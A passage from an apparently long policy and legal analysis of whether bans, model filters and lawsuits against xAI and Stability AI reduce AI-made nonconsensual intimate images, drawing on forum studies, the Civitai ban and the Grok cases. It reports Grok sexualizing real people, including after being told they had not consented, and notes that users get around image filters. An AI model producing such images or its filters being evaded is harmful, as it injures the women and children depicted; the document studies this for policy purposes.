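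They used a method called synthetic control to estimate how these places would have developed without the shock. For each section devoted to fakes, they looked for a weighted mix of the same site's ordinary pornography sections that had closely matched its weekly number of posts before April 28. For example, if 60% of one section plus 40% of another had matched it for months, the same mix gives a reasonable guess at what would have happened afterwards. The estimated effect is the actual number of posts minus the number predicted from the mix.

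They also checked whether chance could explain the gaps. They repeated the calculation for each ordinary section, as if the shock had targeted it, and ranked all the results by how sharply each section had departed from its mix.

| Section | Change in posts per week | Rank among sections tested |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan request board | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |
| Website A, fakes | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, AI-generated | +103 | 1st of 51 |
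| Website B, fakes | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, celebrities | −65 | 8th of 48 |

The first three increases are probably not due to chance, although the 4chan test had too few sections to compare for its p-value to fall below 0.1. The increases are also large relative to the average number of weekly posts over the period, which was about 10,000 on the 4chan board and about 1,500 in the fakes section of Website A. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read the opening posts of 1,000 threads on the 4chan board and found that 86% asked for sexual fakes of real people, mostly private individuals such as classmates, coworkers and girlfriends.

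The paper concludes that the shock mainly moved activity to other sites and that, for many users, "awareness exists, but deterrence does not". The claim about deterrence is well supported, because sharing did not fall at any of the three sites as a whole. The claim that activity moved is weaker, because the increases are too big to consist mostly of people who left MrDeepfakes.

An earlier count found 48,734 posts by 1,880 people on MrDeepfakes, or about 130 posts a week over the site's seven years. Website A alone gained 737 posts a week, more than five times as many. It also gained about 111 newly active contributors a week, or roughly 2,600 over the 23 weeks after the shock, which is more people than had ever posted on MrDeepfakes. MrDeepfakes was probably busier at the end than on average, and some visitors who had never posted there may have started posting elsewhere. But dividing the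 posts gained by the posts lost would give a displacement rate above 500%, and the share of posts that moved cannot exceed 100%, so something else must have caused much of the growth.

One likely cause of the increase is better technology. Alibaba published its first Wan 2.x video models early in 2025, and better tools would increase posts in a section for AI fakes but not in the sections for ordinary pornography that served as the comparison. Website A also began to diverge from the comparison sections in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users expected the law or reacted to a British deadline for online safety rules on March 16. When they moved the start of the shock back to that date, the estimate barely changed, at 763 posts a week. 4chan was offline from April 14 to 25, so its users were still returning when the House voted. Website B's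 "AI-generated" label also covers pictures of invented people.

The law had barely begun to take effect. Its 48-hour removal rule did not bind platforms until May 2026, and the researchers saw no sign of removals on any of the sites. Website A appears not to honour removal requests. The study can therefore show what happened when one site closed amid news of a coming law, but not what enforcement would do.

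Other closures have had similar results. MrDeepfakes itself opened a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake community. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also describe research on FOSTA and SESTA, two US bills of 2018 that targeted sex trafficking and increased websites' liability. Two large sites for sex advertising shut down within weeks. Arrests for prostitution and violence against women seemingly did not change, and within months advertisements and visitors increased significantly at offshore sites beyond the reach of US courts. Sceptics of lawsuits against leading firms predict the same pattern, though people whose income depends on these advertisements have a stronger reason to find a new site than most people who use an image editor.

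### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Until the spring of 2025, Civitai hosted nearly all the public adapters that depict real people. Its payment processors then put pressure on it. It first stopped users from earning money from content showing real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Is Banning AI Generated Incest and Diapers*. In May it banned models that depict real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that the ban would significantly hamper the making of NCII, "at least temporarily".

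Users started saving the models before Civitai announced the ban. Hundreds coordinated on Discord and shared software that copied models to Hugging Face in batches. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 copies there by checking Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models. Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models.

By these figures, about 10% of the models moved. If each copy is as harmful as the original, the formula R(1 − d·h) gives 50,000 × (1 − 0.1), so the ban removed about 45,000 models of real people from the public hubs. That would be a large success, but the number of files is a poor measure of how much people use them. The archivists probably saved the most popular models first, so the tenth that moved may account for most of the use. The archivists may also have posted copies in places the reporter did not check.

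The copies were harder to find, however. They had bland names on Hugging Face, and a search there for a celebrity would not bring them up. Only someone who knew about a separate index could tell which file was which. This hardly matters to an experienced user but may stop a newcomer. A hidden copy that fewer people download does less harm than the original, so h in the formula is below 1 for the models that moved.

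Medeiros and colleagues provide a second rough measure, because their forum data start on June 9, 2025, a few weeks after the ban. In 165 days of 4chan discussions, they found 156 adapters depicting 141 female celebrities, or about one adapter a day. Before the ban, Civitai's users published about 43 adapters of real people a day, so the forum replaced about 2% of the earlier flow. The real replacement rate must be higher, since Medeiros and colleagues also describe people passing files through temporary file-sharing services and private messaging groups, where nobody can count them.

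Neither figure covers people who already had the adapters they wanted. Wagner and Cetinic point out that a ban does not delete adapters stored on users' own computers. Anyone without an adapter can still train one at home.

Nobody has measured whether people made less NCII after the ban. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that requests and posts at the three sites increased over a period that included the ban, so the ban did not cause a visible drop there, but it could have slowed the growth.

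The models that moved went to Hugging Face, a well-known company worth billions of dollars, so victims and courts can reach it. Kamachee and colleagues report that some of the models stayed there for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. Misuse moved easily partly because this second large company was slow to act.

### The filtered version of Stable Diffusion

Stability AI filtered adult images out of the training data for the second generation of Stable Diffusion. This is the only case in which a developer made its own model safer and outsiders could see what users did next. Besides explicit pictures, Kamachee and colleagues counted the derivatives that users had tagged as sexual and calculated the ratio of these to derivatives without that tag. Dividing the count by the ratio gives the approximate number of other derivatives.

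| Generation | Adult images filtered from training data | Sexual derivatives | Sexual derivatives per other derivative | Other derivatives (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1.x) | No | 37,075 | 0.49 | 76,000 |
| Second (2.x) | Yes | 186 | 0.20 | 930 |
| Third (SDXL) | Apparently not | 19,015 | 0.69 | 28,000 |

The second generation has about 200 times fewer sexual derivatives than the first, but it also has about 80 times fewer other derivatives. Most of the difference is therefore because the model is less popular overall. If it had been as popular as the first generation for ordinary purposes, and its ratio of sexual to other derivatives had stayed at 0.20, it would have about 15,000 sexual derivatives, 60% fewer than the first generation.

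Both sides can use this case. Defenders of liability can point out that the filter worked. A filtered model can always learn to produce sexual images from enough examples, but very few people retrained the second generation to do so. When Stability AI apparently dropped the filter, sexual derivatives returned in large numbers. The developer's choice therefore strongly affected how people used each new model.

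Sceptics can answer that nearly all of those people were still making sexual images with the first generation. They did not have to look for a substitute, because the older model was already on their computers and had many add-ons. The displacement rate was probably close to 100% among people who had the first generation and wanted sexual images.

No one can calculate it exactly, because researchers would need to know how many sexual images people would have made with an unfiltered second generation, and how many of those they made with the first generation instead. The filter may still have lowered h a little. People who kept the older model had to wait until July 2023 for an unfiltered successor, so for about eight months their pictures were probably somewhat less convincing than they might have been. With d at 1 and an invented h of 0.9, the formula gives a 10% reduction in harm.

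The result could have been very different if Stability AI had also filtered its first generation of models, because users would then have had no good free model to go back to. A court cannot bring that about now for still images, since millions of people have the old models. A court order could still matter for a new ability that no open-weight model has yet.

### Piracy

Kamachee and colleagues rely on piracy research that found legal sales rose by 11% to 14% when search engines removed links to pirated copies. The research also found that people shifted towards legal sources when search engines only ranked piracy sites lower.

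These percentages are not displacement rates, because the change in sales alone is not enough for the formula. In an invented example, people buy 100 films and pirate 100. Removing some links stops 30 of the pirated downloads, and sales rise by 12%, to 112. At least 12 of the 30 downloads did not move to another pirate site, so the displacement rate is at most 60%. If removing the links had stopped 60 downloads, the same rise in sales would allow a rate of up to 80%.

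British courts have provided a better test, because they ordered internet providers to block piracy sites in several rounds. In *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, Danaher, Hersh, Smith and Telang (2020) compared people who had used the blocked sites with people who had not. When the courts blocked a single dominant site in 2012, its users made more visits to other piracy sites and to sites that help people get around blocks, and did not turn to legal services. When the courts blocked 53 sites at once in 2014, users pirated less and used legal subscription services 7% to 12% more. Blocking 19 sites in 2013 had similar results.

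The users and the films were much the same in each round, and the results differed because of how many sites closed together. After the larger rounds, a pirate could no longer find an equally good free site with one search. This suggests that suing one leading firm while everything else stays open would work less well than putting pressure on many suppliers at the same time.

The comparison between piracy and NCII has an important weakness. Someone who can't pirate a film can watch it lawfully for a few dollars, but there is no lawful way to get a sexual image of a particular woman without her consent. Some people will accept ordinary pornography or a picture of an invented person instead, but those who want to humiliate her will not. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found that control over women and public humiliation, as well as sexual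 interest, motivated requests for such images.

### Painkillers and heroin

OxyContin is a strong prescription painkiller that many Americans misused by crushing or dissolving the tablets. In August 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, replaced the tablets with a version much harder to crush or dissolve. The change closely resembles a safety filter, because Purdue kept selling the drug to lawful customers and made only the misuse harder.

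Cicero, Ellis and Surratt (2012), in *Effect of Abuse-Deterrent Formulation of OxyContin*, surveyed more than 2,500 people entering treatment for opioid dependence. After an abuse-deterrent tablet replaced the original, the share who named OxyContin as their main drug fell from about 36% to 13% in less than two years. They also interviewed a smaller group who had misused both versions. About 24% of this group had found a way around the new tablet's abuse deterrent, and 66% had switched to another opioid, most often heroin.

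Evans, Lieber and Power (2019) found in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* that heroin deaths began to climb the month after the 2010 reformulation, and climbed faster where heroin had already been easy to get. They estimated that each prescription opioid death the new tablet prevented was offset by a heroin death. Other researchers, including Compton, Jones and Baldwin (2016), argue that heroin use was already rising before 2010, in which case the new tablet caused less of the increase.

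Here the data fit the formula. If R deaths are prevented but each is replaced by a heroin death, d·h equals 1 and the benefit, R(1 − d·h), is zero. The interviews give a rough value for d of 0.66, so h is 1 / 0.66, or about 1.5, meaning that a person who switched to heroin was about one and a half times as likely to die. That figure is only an illustration, because the two studies covered different groups. But it shows that even if a third of users stop altogether, the policy can still fail if the substitute is more dangerous for the rest.

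Sceptics fear the same result from lawsuits against leading firms. Heroin was more dangerous than the tablets because street drugs vary in strength and people inject them. For NCII, there is much less evidence that an image made with a substitute tool does more harm than one made with the original tool.

### Why people switch in some cases and not in others

Most of the differences between these cases seem to come from how good the nearest substitute is, how badly users want the product, and how much effort it takes to switch.

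| Change | Nearest substitute | Users | Effort of switching | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One piracy site blocked | Other piracy sites with the same films | Mostly casual | One search | Users moved to other piracy sites |
| 53 piracy sites blocked | Legal services with many of the same films | Mostly casual | Finding an unblocked site, or paying | Less piracy, more legal viewing |
| OxyContin made harder to crush | Heroin, with a similar effect | Often dependent | Finding a dealer | Most of those interviewed switched |
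| Stable Diffusion filtered | The older version | Hobbyists who wanted sexual content | None | Few adopted the filtered version |
| Models of real people banned on Civitai | Hidden copies, or a new adapter | Both casual and committed | Knowing where to look, or some skill | About a tenth of the models moved; use unknown |

Some people who make NCII are much more determined than others. In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) studied 4,847 paid requests that Civitai's users posted between October 2023 and January 2025, before the ban, and confirmed that 323 were for images or models of real people. A fifth of all requesters posted about half of the requests, and the requests for real people were even more concentrated among a few users. People who repeatedly pay strangers for such work are likely to find another source.

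Many forum users are also committed. Medeiros and colleagues found that members of the communities they studied often knew about the new laws but were unconcerned about them. More experienced members write guides and answer questions, and the researchers linked these members to 56% of the cases in which a newcomer started making images. This help makes it easier for anyone who reaches the forum to switch suppliers.

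For people who never visit such forums, the nearest substitute is a nudify app, and switching takes little effort. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue identified 181 websites that turn photographs of real people into sexual images or videos. Most offer a few free images and then charge as little as $1 each. Of the 163 accessible in the UK in April 2026, only two checked that users were adults. More than half of the visits to the ten largest sites were direct and a quarter came from search engines, so most of these visitors had presumably decided what they wanted before they arrived.

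These facts suggest a high displacement rate when one nudify app closes, since its customers were already looking for such a service and have 180 others to choose from. They are much weaker evidence about people who would never have looked for an app.

### Grok after January 2026

Most of the people who used Grok to undress women on X probably belonged to that second group. Grok is the only case here that involves a leading firm's closed model, so it is the most relevant to lawsuits. But nobody appears to have published data on where its users went after X restricted the image feature.

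A few partial figures are available. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) reported that ten leading nudify websites had more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier, which is a useful baseline from before the surge. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue collected its data between December 2025 and March 2026, a period that includes the January restrictions, and puts the traffic of its 181 sites at over 40 million unique visitors a month. The two figures cannot show whether traffic rose, because the Institute counted many more sites than Indicator did, and counted visitors instead of visits. The Institute also traced 1.3 million visits to nudify sites and apps back to X. That number should have jumped in January if Grok's former users had followed links from X to such apps, but a single total cannot show whether it did.

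The forums can't have absorbed many former Grok users. Conger and colleagues estimate that Grok posted about 200,000 sexualized images of women a day at the height of the surge. Cui and colleagues counted fewer than 600 AI-made sexual images and videos a day on the 4chan request board in the weeks after the restrictions. Even if former Grok users accounted for all of these, those posts would have replaced only about 0.3% of Grok's peak daily number. If a large share of the abuse did move, it must have gone to nudify apps, private use of open-weight models, or other parts of Grok.

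Many users had no need to leave Grok, because the January limits did not cover its website, which still produced explicit images for free (Futurism, 2026). *X's Grok chatbot is still generating fake nude images* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the restrictions slowed the flow on X, but that journalists could still find or make such images in February and June; IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) also describes the June findings. *The Most Popular Grok Feature Is, Apparently, Exactly What You Think* (Bell, 2026) reports that adult content accounted for "well over half" of Grok's traffic in June. That figure includes pictures of invented people and other lawful material, but it shows that the company did not give up its adult audience when X tightened its rules.

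The surge might also have ended without any restriction. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*, published at the height of the surge, predicted that the requests on X would probably "peter out" as the trend faded. It also reported that a sizable part of the visible feed seemed to come from adult performers asking Grok to undress their own pictures for publicity. If interest was already falling, some of the January drop was not misuse blocked by the restrictions, and counting it as part of R would overstate their effect.

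Neither R nor d is therefore known for Grok, and h depends on whether people posted the replacement pictures, but the other cases can suggest a range. Suppose that 66% of the blocked users went elsewhere, as in the interviews about OxyContin. That is probably too high for people who had only tried a feature beside a photograph. If they posted the new pictures just as publicly, the restrictions would have avoided 34% of the harm. If they kept the pictures to themselves, and a private picture does 30% as much harm as a public one (an invented figure), the restrictions would have avoided about 80%. For total harm to rise at that displacement rate, each displaced picture would have to do more than one and a half times the harm of the one it replaced on X, which is hard to believe when the original appeared in public under the victim's own post.

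Researchers could still get a better answer. Malaysia and Indonesia cut off access over the images on January 11, 2026, while most countries never did. Web traffic companies can estimate visits to nudify sites by country. If visits rose more in Malaysia and Indonesia over the following weeks than in similar countries that kept access, the difference would give a first estimate of how many people had switched. The 4chan request board is also archived, so the method that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro applied to the events of 2025 would work for January 2026.

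## What lawsuits against a leading firm have done so far

A lawsuit can reduce abuse, or move it elsewhere, only if the sued firm changes its product in response. xAI is the best firm to study, because victims, cities, states and a Dutch nonprofit have brought at least ten lawsuits over Grok's sexual images since January 2026. By early December no US court had decided whether xAI was liable, though a Dutch court had ordered an interim ban. xAI made its main changes to Grok on X by mid-January, before most of the plaintiffs sued.

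### The cases

| Plaintiff | Filed in 2026 | Court | Main claims | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashley St. Clair, an influencer and the mother of one of Musk's children | January 15 | New York | Images made without her consent | In July a judge refused to halt the case's transfer to Texas |
| Four people, for a proposed class | January 23 | Federal court, San José, California | Design defect, negligence, public nuisance, use of likeness, defamation | On September 28 a judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas |
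| Offlimits, a Dutch nonprofit | February 24 | Amsterdam | Data protection and criminal law | Interim ban on March 26 |
| Three Tennessee teenagers, for a proposed class | March | Federal court, Northern California | Child exploitation, trafficking, California law | No ruling on the merits |
| City of Baltimore | March 24 | Baltimore | Consumer protection | No ruling on the merits |
| Jess Asato, a British member of parliament | By early June | High Court, London | Misuse of private information, data protection | xAI's defence, dated October 29 |
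| Survivors of child sexual abuse, for a proposed class | August | Federal court, Northern California | Use of CSAM in training | No ruling on the merits |
| Virginia and Oregon, separately | November 23 | Each under its own state law | Consumer protection | Just filed |
| New Mexico | December 1 | State court, Santa Fe | Unfair and deceptive practices | Just filed |

The January 23 case began with the South Carolina woman whose photograph Grok altered. In the *Class Action Complaint* (2026) filed by her lawyers, Berger Montague, she seeks to represent everyone in the United States whom Grok has shown in sexualized or revealing images without consent. According to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026), the other plaintiffs are two X users and a woman who alleges that her father used Grok to alter pictures of her as a child. Those pictures never appeared on X,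 so her claim concerns the images Grok made, not posts by its public account.

The Tennessee teenagers' suit could reach beyond xAI's own products. Their law firm, Lieff Cabraser (2026), alleges that an offender made sexual images of the girls with a phone app that sent its requests to Grok on xAI's servers, under a licence from xAI. If the plaintiffs can prove this, a judgment would give xAI a reason to check and cut off the small apps that buy access to its model, which is the remedy Shavell proposes for operators who cannot pay.

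In the August case, a survivor of child sexual abuse alleges that xAI trained Grok on images of that abuse. According to CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that xAI's terms let it train on whatever people post on X, so it probably trained on any abuse material posted there. Their lawyers also say that police records identify the survivor's images by hash values, or digital fingerprints, and that these have turned up in Grok's output. Matching fingerprints would be strong evidence that known files circulated on X, but the plaintiffs would still have to show that Grok learned from them.

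Virginia and Oregon were the first US states to sue, according to *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk’s SpaceX over Grok’s sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Their suits name SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February, and several of its subsidiaries. New Mexico followed with an 83-page complaint (Willis, 2026, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children*). It also names Musk personally. According to *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, argues that a company must answer for the harm it could have foreseen when it released a product to millions.

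### Whose content a Grok image is

Section 230 protects a service only from claims over information that someone else provided. The statute counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as its provider. xAI could therefore lose the protection even if a user also helped create a picture.

In 2008 a federal appeals court applied this test to Roommates.com, a site for finding shared housing. The site lost its protection for questions about sex and family status because it had written them and required users to answer. It kept its protection for whatever users wrote in an open comment box. xAI can compare Grok's request field to the comment box, since the user picks the photograph and describes the change. Its opponents can answer that a comment box only displays what a user typed, while Grok creates a new picture. The City of Baltimore (2026) stresses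 in its complaint that Grok "is designed to generate novel content".

Two rulings from early 2026 suggest where Section 230's protection of platforms may end. In Doe v. X Corp., which The Volokh Conspiracy's *X and XXX (but No XX)* (2026) reproduces in part, a man sued because somebody had copied his commercial pornography and posted it on X. Judge Reed O'Connor of the Northern District of Texas held that Section 230 barred the claims, but in that case the user had supplied the whole image and Grok had made none of it. In Bouck v. Meta, a California case about advertisements, the court read the protection more narrowly. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter (2026) conclude that platforms may lose Section 230's protection for advertising made with their own AI tools, if other courts also treat the output as the platform's creation. That reasoning favours victims of images made with Grok, but neither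 ruling binds the judge in San José.

Some plaintiffs have chosen claims that Section 230 may not block. FOSTA, the 2018 sex-trafficking law, exempted certain trafficking claims, which may be why the teenagers' lawyers included one. The states rely on consumer protection law. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that Virginia accuses the companies of misrepresenting their safeguards. Those statements are the companies' own content because they describe the companies' own product.

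A consumer protection claim may lead to fewer changes in Grok. If a court found only that xAI had misled people about its filters, the company could comply by no longer promising them. Virginia and New Mexico also object to the missing safeguards themselves, so they may win a broader order. But those parts of their cases bring back the dispute about responsibility for what users do.

### Whether Grok is a defective product

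The class action's first claim is strict liability for a defective design. The lawyers allege that Grok lacks safeguards to ensure that people shown in sexualized images have consented, makes such images, posts them, and cannot delete its own posts when the person shown objects. The last two alleged defects involve Grok's account on X rather than the model's abilities, so a court could order changes to the account without deciding how safe an image model has to be. Users could not easily replace the lost features, because no downloadable model can post in the replies of a large social network.

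The plaintiffs also have to show that a safer design was feasible, and their lawyers cite xAI's competitors as evidence. OpenAI and Google filter sexual and abusive images out of their training data. Many companies also block suspicious requests, hire outsiders to try to defeat the safeguards before release, and use software to check finished images and withhold any that break the rules. xAI will find it hard to call these measures impractical when its rivals sell popular products that use them. This argument would be much weaker against the first company to offer a new ability, because nobody else would yet have shown that a filter works.

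The complaint also cites xAI's published instructions for Grok, which prohibited CSAM but placed "no restrictions on adult sexual content" unless the model was told otherwise. xAI had therefore considered which sexual material to prohibit and left out adult deepfakes, which makes the omission harder to describe as an oversight.

The plaintiffs' lawyers overstate their case when they write that any one safeguard would have prevented the images. Users get around filters, as the jailbreak tests on open-weight models showed. But the plaintiffs need only prove that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, and a simple filter could have caught many of the repetitive requests that users sent to Grok.

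A court may also decide that Grok is a service and not a product, which would leave negligence as the main claim. Another obstacle is that the plaintiff's injury is mostly emotional. She took about five hours of unpaid time off work to try to have the picture removed, and X removed it on the third day. Her lawyers concede that individual losses are "relatively modest" and that few victims could afford to sue alone.

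### Where a victim may sue

xAI and X prefer to defend these cases in Texas. Since November 2024, X's terms of service have required users to sue in the northern part of the state, and xAI's terms contain a similar clause. X's headquarters are in a different district. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told KQED that the companies were engaging in "a form of judge shopping".

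In the San José case, xAI sought a transfer, arguing that the three plaintiffs who use X had accepted its terms by clicking "Got it" on a notice and continuing to use their accounts. Their lawyers answered that xAI had produced no image of the sign-up screens, and that one plaintiff had joined in 2009, when the terms did not bind users to later changes. On September 28, Judge P. Casey Pitts refused to transfer the case or to pause it during related criminal proceedings, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

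A month earlier, another judge in the same district had ruled that Grok's own terms did not bind a user who was suing over privacy. According to Goldman's *Grok’s TOS Formation Failed*, the judge faulted the notice of the terms for appearing in small grey text below four sign-up buttons, after a line addressed to people who already had an account. Goldman considers such faults trivially easy to fix, so future users may find it harder to avoid litigating in Texas.

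St. Clair has been less successful. A judge in New York ordered her case moved to Texas and in July refused to pause the transfer while she asked an appeals court to intervene, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026). xAI has also sued her in Texas for breaking its terms by filing in New York. That case is before Judge O'Connor, according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026). St. Clair has called the suit "jurisdictional bullying".

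These clauses matter most to people who use X. A victim who never opened an account has not agreed to them, so she may find it easier to choose her court than a user would. Weil's argument that tort law should protect bystanders applies to her, but many of Grok's victims on X were users whose photographs came from their own posts.

### Two European cases

Jahangir (2026) reports in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* that Offlimits went to court because it thought regulators were moving too slowly. It won an interim order 30 days after the date of its summons. The San José plaintiffs needed eight months to resolve whether their case could continue in California.

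xAI and X told the Amsterdam court that their filters rejected sensitive requests. Offlimits produced screenshots in which Grok still sexualized a photograph of a real person. Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, writes that the court found the companies had not shown their measures to be effective. The court also held that they must prevent unlawful pictures even though users write the requests.

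This order is the closest any court has come to deciding the central dispute over Grok, but its value elsewhere is limited. It is provisional and rests on European data protection law and Dutch criminal law, and the court did not have to consider anything like Section 230. The order covers people who live in the Netherlands and images made or distributed there. Offlimits argues that it applies worldwide in practice, because Grok does not check where the person in a photograph lives.

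Asato wants the High Court in London to order permanent technical measures that stop Grok from making manipulated images of her. Claims Journal's *Musk’s SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker’s Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) reports xAI's defence that sensible viewers would recognize the images still online as fictitious, so they reveal nothing private. The company adds that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". Asato replies that the company admits it rewrote users' requests to add its own graphic details. If so, American plaintiffs could use this to argue that xAI helped to create the content.

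### What a defeat would cost

Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each willful violation of its law, and New Mexico is asking for $5,000. The totals depend on what the courts count as a violation. New Mexico refers to dozens of images of its residents. If the court counted 50 such images as one violation each, the penalty would be $250,000. If Virginia's court counted 100,000 images as one violation each, the penalty would be $250 million. Both states also want the companies to give up their profits from the alleged violations.

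Possible damages in the class action have a similar range. California's law on the use of a person's likeness provides at least $750 for each victim. The complaint estimates hundreds of class members. At the $750 minimum, a class of 500 would receive $375,000 in total, and a class of 100,000 would receive $75 million.

The Dutch penalty is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million (about $11.5 million). In January xAI charged $30 a month for its basic Grok subscription, so about 32,000 subscribers would pay that much in a year. The limit is probably too low to deter a company that believes the images attract many subscribers. But the order also forbids X to offer Grok while the companies are in breach, which could cost them far more.

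### What xAI changed, and when

X limited Grok's image requests to paying subscribers on January 8 or 9. By then, journalists had been covering the images for days and US politicians had condemned them. Rankin describes this as a response to national bans and investigations, but Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok later, on January 10 and 11 respectively. In Virginia's view, the change only made the images profitable.

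By January 14, revealing images had become much rarer in Grok's public posts. xAI then announced that it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing in some places. St. Clair sued on January 15. The next day California's attorney general, who had opened an investigation that week, demanded that xAI stop breaking state law, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*. The class action followed a week later.

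None of these lawsuits can have caused changes made before it was filed. But xAI may have made those changes because it expected to be sued, as Weil predicts companies will do, and its lawyers would have known of the risk from the first day of the surge. Apple and Google could also have threatened to remove Grok from their app stores, and outsiders might not have known if they did so privately.

xAI's choice of where to apply its new limits is better evidence that law affected its conduct. The company said it would block such images "where it's illegal". The class action's lawyers wrote that this had reduced the images in Britain but done nothing in the United States. That is an exaggeration, because the share of revealing images had already fallen across Grok's public posts. But xAI did promise more in places with a clear prohibition, even though the publicity was worldwide. Regulators and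 prosecutors mostly enforce those prohibitions, so this is weaker evidence about private claims for damages.

Later in January, 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI. They had met with the company and acknowledged its efforts, but said it "must do more than disable" the tools (Kelley Drye, *35 State AGs Don't Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*). They wanted xAI to make Grok incapable of producing nonconsensual intimate images, remove the existing ones, act against the users responsible, and let everyone on X decide whether Grok may edit their content (D.C. Attorney General, *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood*).

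xAI has visibly acted on the third demand, by suspending accounts and suing one of its users in July. This also supports its legal position that users are to blame. It has made much less visible progress on the first. Reuters found in early February that Grok still sexualized people even when told that they had not consented. Reports of such images in June came three months after the Dutch order, though pictures of people outside the Netherlands would not necessarily breach it.

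So far the lawsuits seem to have changed xAI's legal strategy more than its product. The company has sued St. Clair and a user, and it challenged Minnesota's ban on nudification tools in court but failed to block it in September. The plaintiffs in San José allege that xAI revised its terms during their case. In an October securities filing, the company warned investors that Virginia might sue.

### Firms that had filters first

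OpenAI's filters date from April 2022, almost four years before the Grok suits, and Google's safeguards also came before the suits. Both companies worked under much the same American liability law as xAI, so the law alone cannot explain why they filtered and xAI did not. OpenAI and Google may have feared lawsuits more, or cared more about their reputations and business customers. xAI had advertised from the start that Grok would answer "spicy" questions that other systems refused.

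The comparison supports both sceptics and defenders of liability, because nobody can observe what OpenAI and Google would have done if they had been certain that no court would ever hold them liable. Sceptics could conclude that firms adopt filters without being sued. Defenders could answer that voluntary caution lasts only until a competitor sees a profit in abandoning it, and that lawsuits are meant to deter that competitor.

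xAI's history cannot isolate the effect of liability either. Within about two weeks it faced bad publicity, national bans, government investigations and its first lawsuits, while the fashion for such requests may already have been fading. Outsiders can count Grok's public posts but not what people make on its website. The largest legal costs, if there are any, still lie ahead, since a company may resist change while it expects to win and give in after a defeat.

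Courts can order xAI to hand over internal messages, which could show why it limited the feature in January. But those messages would explain the decisions of one unusual company, which owns the social network where the images appeared and deliberately sells adult content. Other leading firms have less to gain from such images and already block most of them, so a judgment that changed xAI's conduct might change very little at OpenAI or Google.

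## Whether the law can reach open-weight developers and small providers

xAI can change Grok at any time, because Grok runs on xAI's own servers. A company that has published a model's weights cannot change the copies other people hold, so a lawsuit against it has to concern what it did before release. Victims brought such a claim in July 2026, when the Tennessee teenagers already suing xAI amended their complaint. Two more plaintiffs joined them, and they added Stability AI, the London company behind Stable Diffusion, as a defendant. Their law firm, Lieff Cabraser, alleges that Stability AI trained early models on a dataset known to contain CSAM and released them without adequate safeguards, and that these models became the basis of nudify apps.

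Stability AI called any suggestion that safety is not a top priority "categorically wrong", according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims against the company.

### Proving which model an app used

The teenagers alleged in March that the app on the offender's phone sent its requests to Grok. The July complaint adds that the app relied on Stability AI's image tools. Both could be true, since an app can use more than one model, but the claim about Stability AI is harder to prove. xAI's records should show whether the app's operator bought access to Grok. A downloaded model sends nothing back to its developer, so proof against Stability AI has to come from the operator or the pictures.

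The same difficulty affects the proposed class. It covers everyone in the United States whose real childhood pictures were turned into explicit images through apps built on Stability AI's models. Few of them could tell that they belong to it.

The plaintiffs accuse both companies of negligence, defective design, public nuisance, producing CSAM and benefiting from sex trafficking. They also rely on Masha's Law, a federal statute that lets victims of certain child exploitation crimes claim $150,000 each without proving the size of their loss, which is usually hard to do for emotional injuries. Stability AI can answer that it committed none of those crimes, because publishing a model is very different from knowingly making an abusive picture. The negligence and defective design claims fit its conduct better.

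### Duty, foreseeability and the people in between

Stability AI never dealt with the teenagers and can argue that it owed them no duty of care. But in a passage quoted in CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands*, the teenagers argue that Stability AI knew its models would "foreseeably be used to generate CSAM" unless it built in safeguards.

The strength of that argument depends on when the model was released. When Stability AI published its first models in August 2022, people had been using AI to fake nude pictures for about five years, so some misuse was foreseeable. But researchers did not report CSAM in the training data until December 2023, so the plaintiffs need other evidence that the company knew about it in 2022. By July 2023, when Stability AI released its third generation, the misuse of the first was public knowledge and the company had already published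 a filtered second generation. The plaintiffs' case is strongest for the 2023 model and weaker if the app used an older one.

The app might have used a model that Stability AI did not publish. Runway, which had helped develop Stable Diffusion, released the popular version 1.5 in October 2022.

Fine-tuners, the app's operator and the offender also stand between the developer and the victim. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that open-weight models are often modified many times in several countries, which makes it harder to determine who is accountable.

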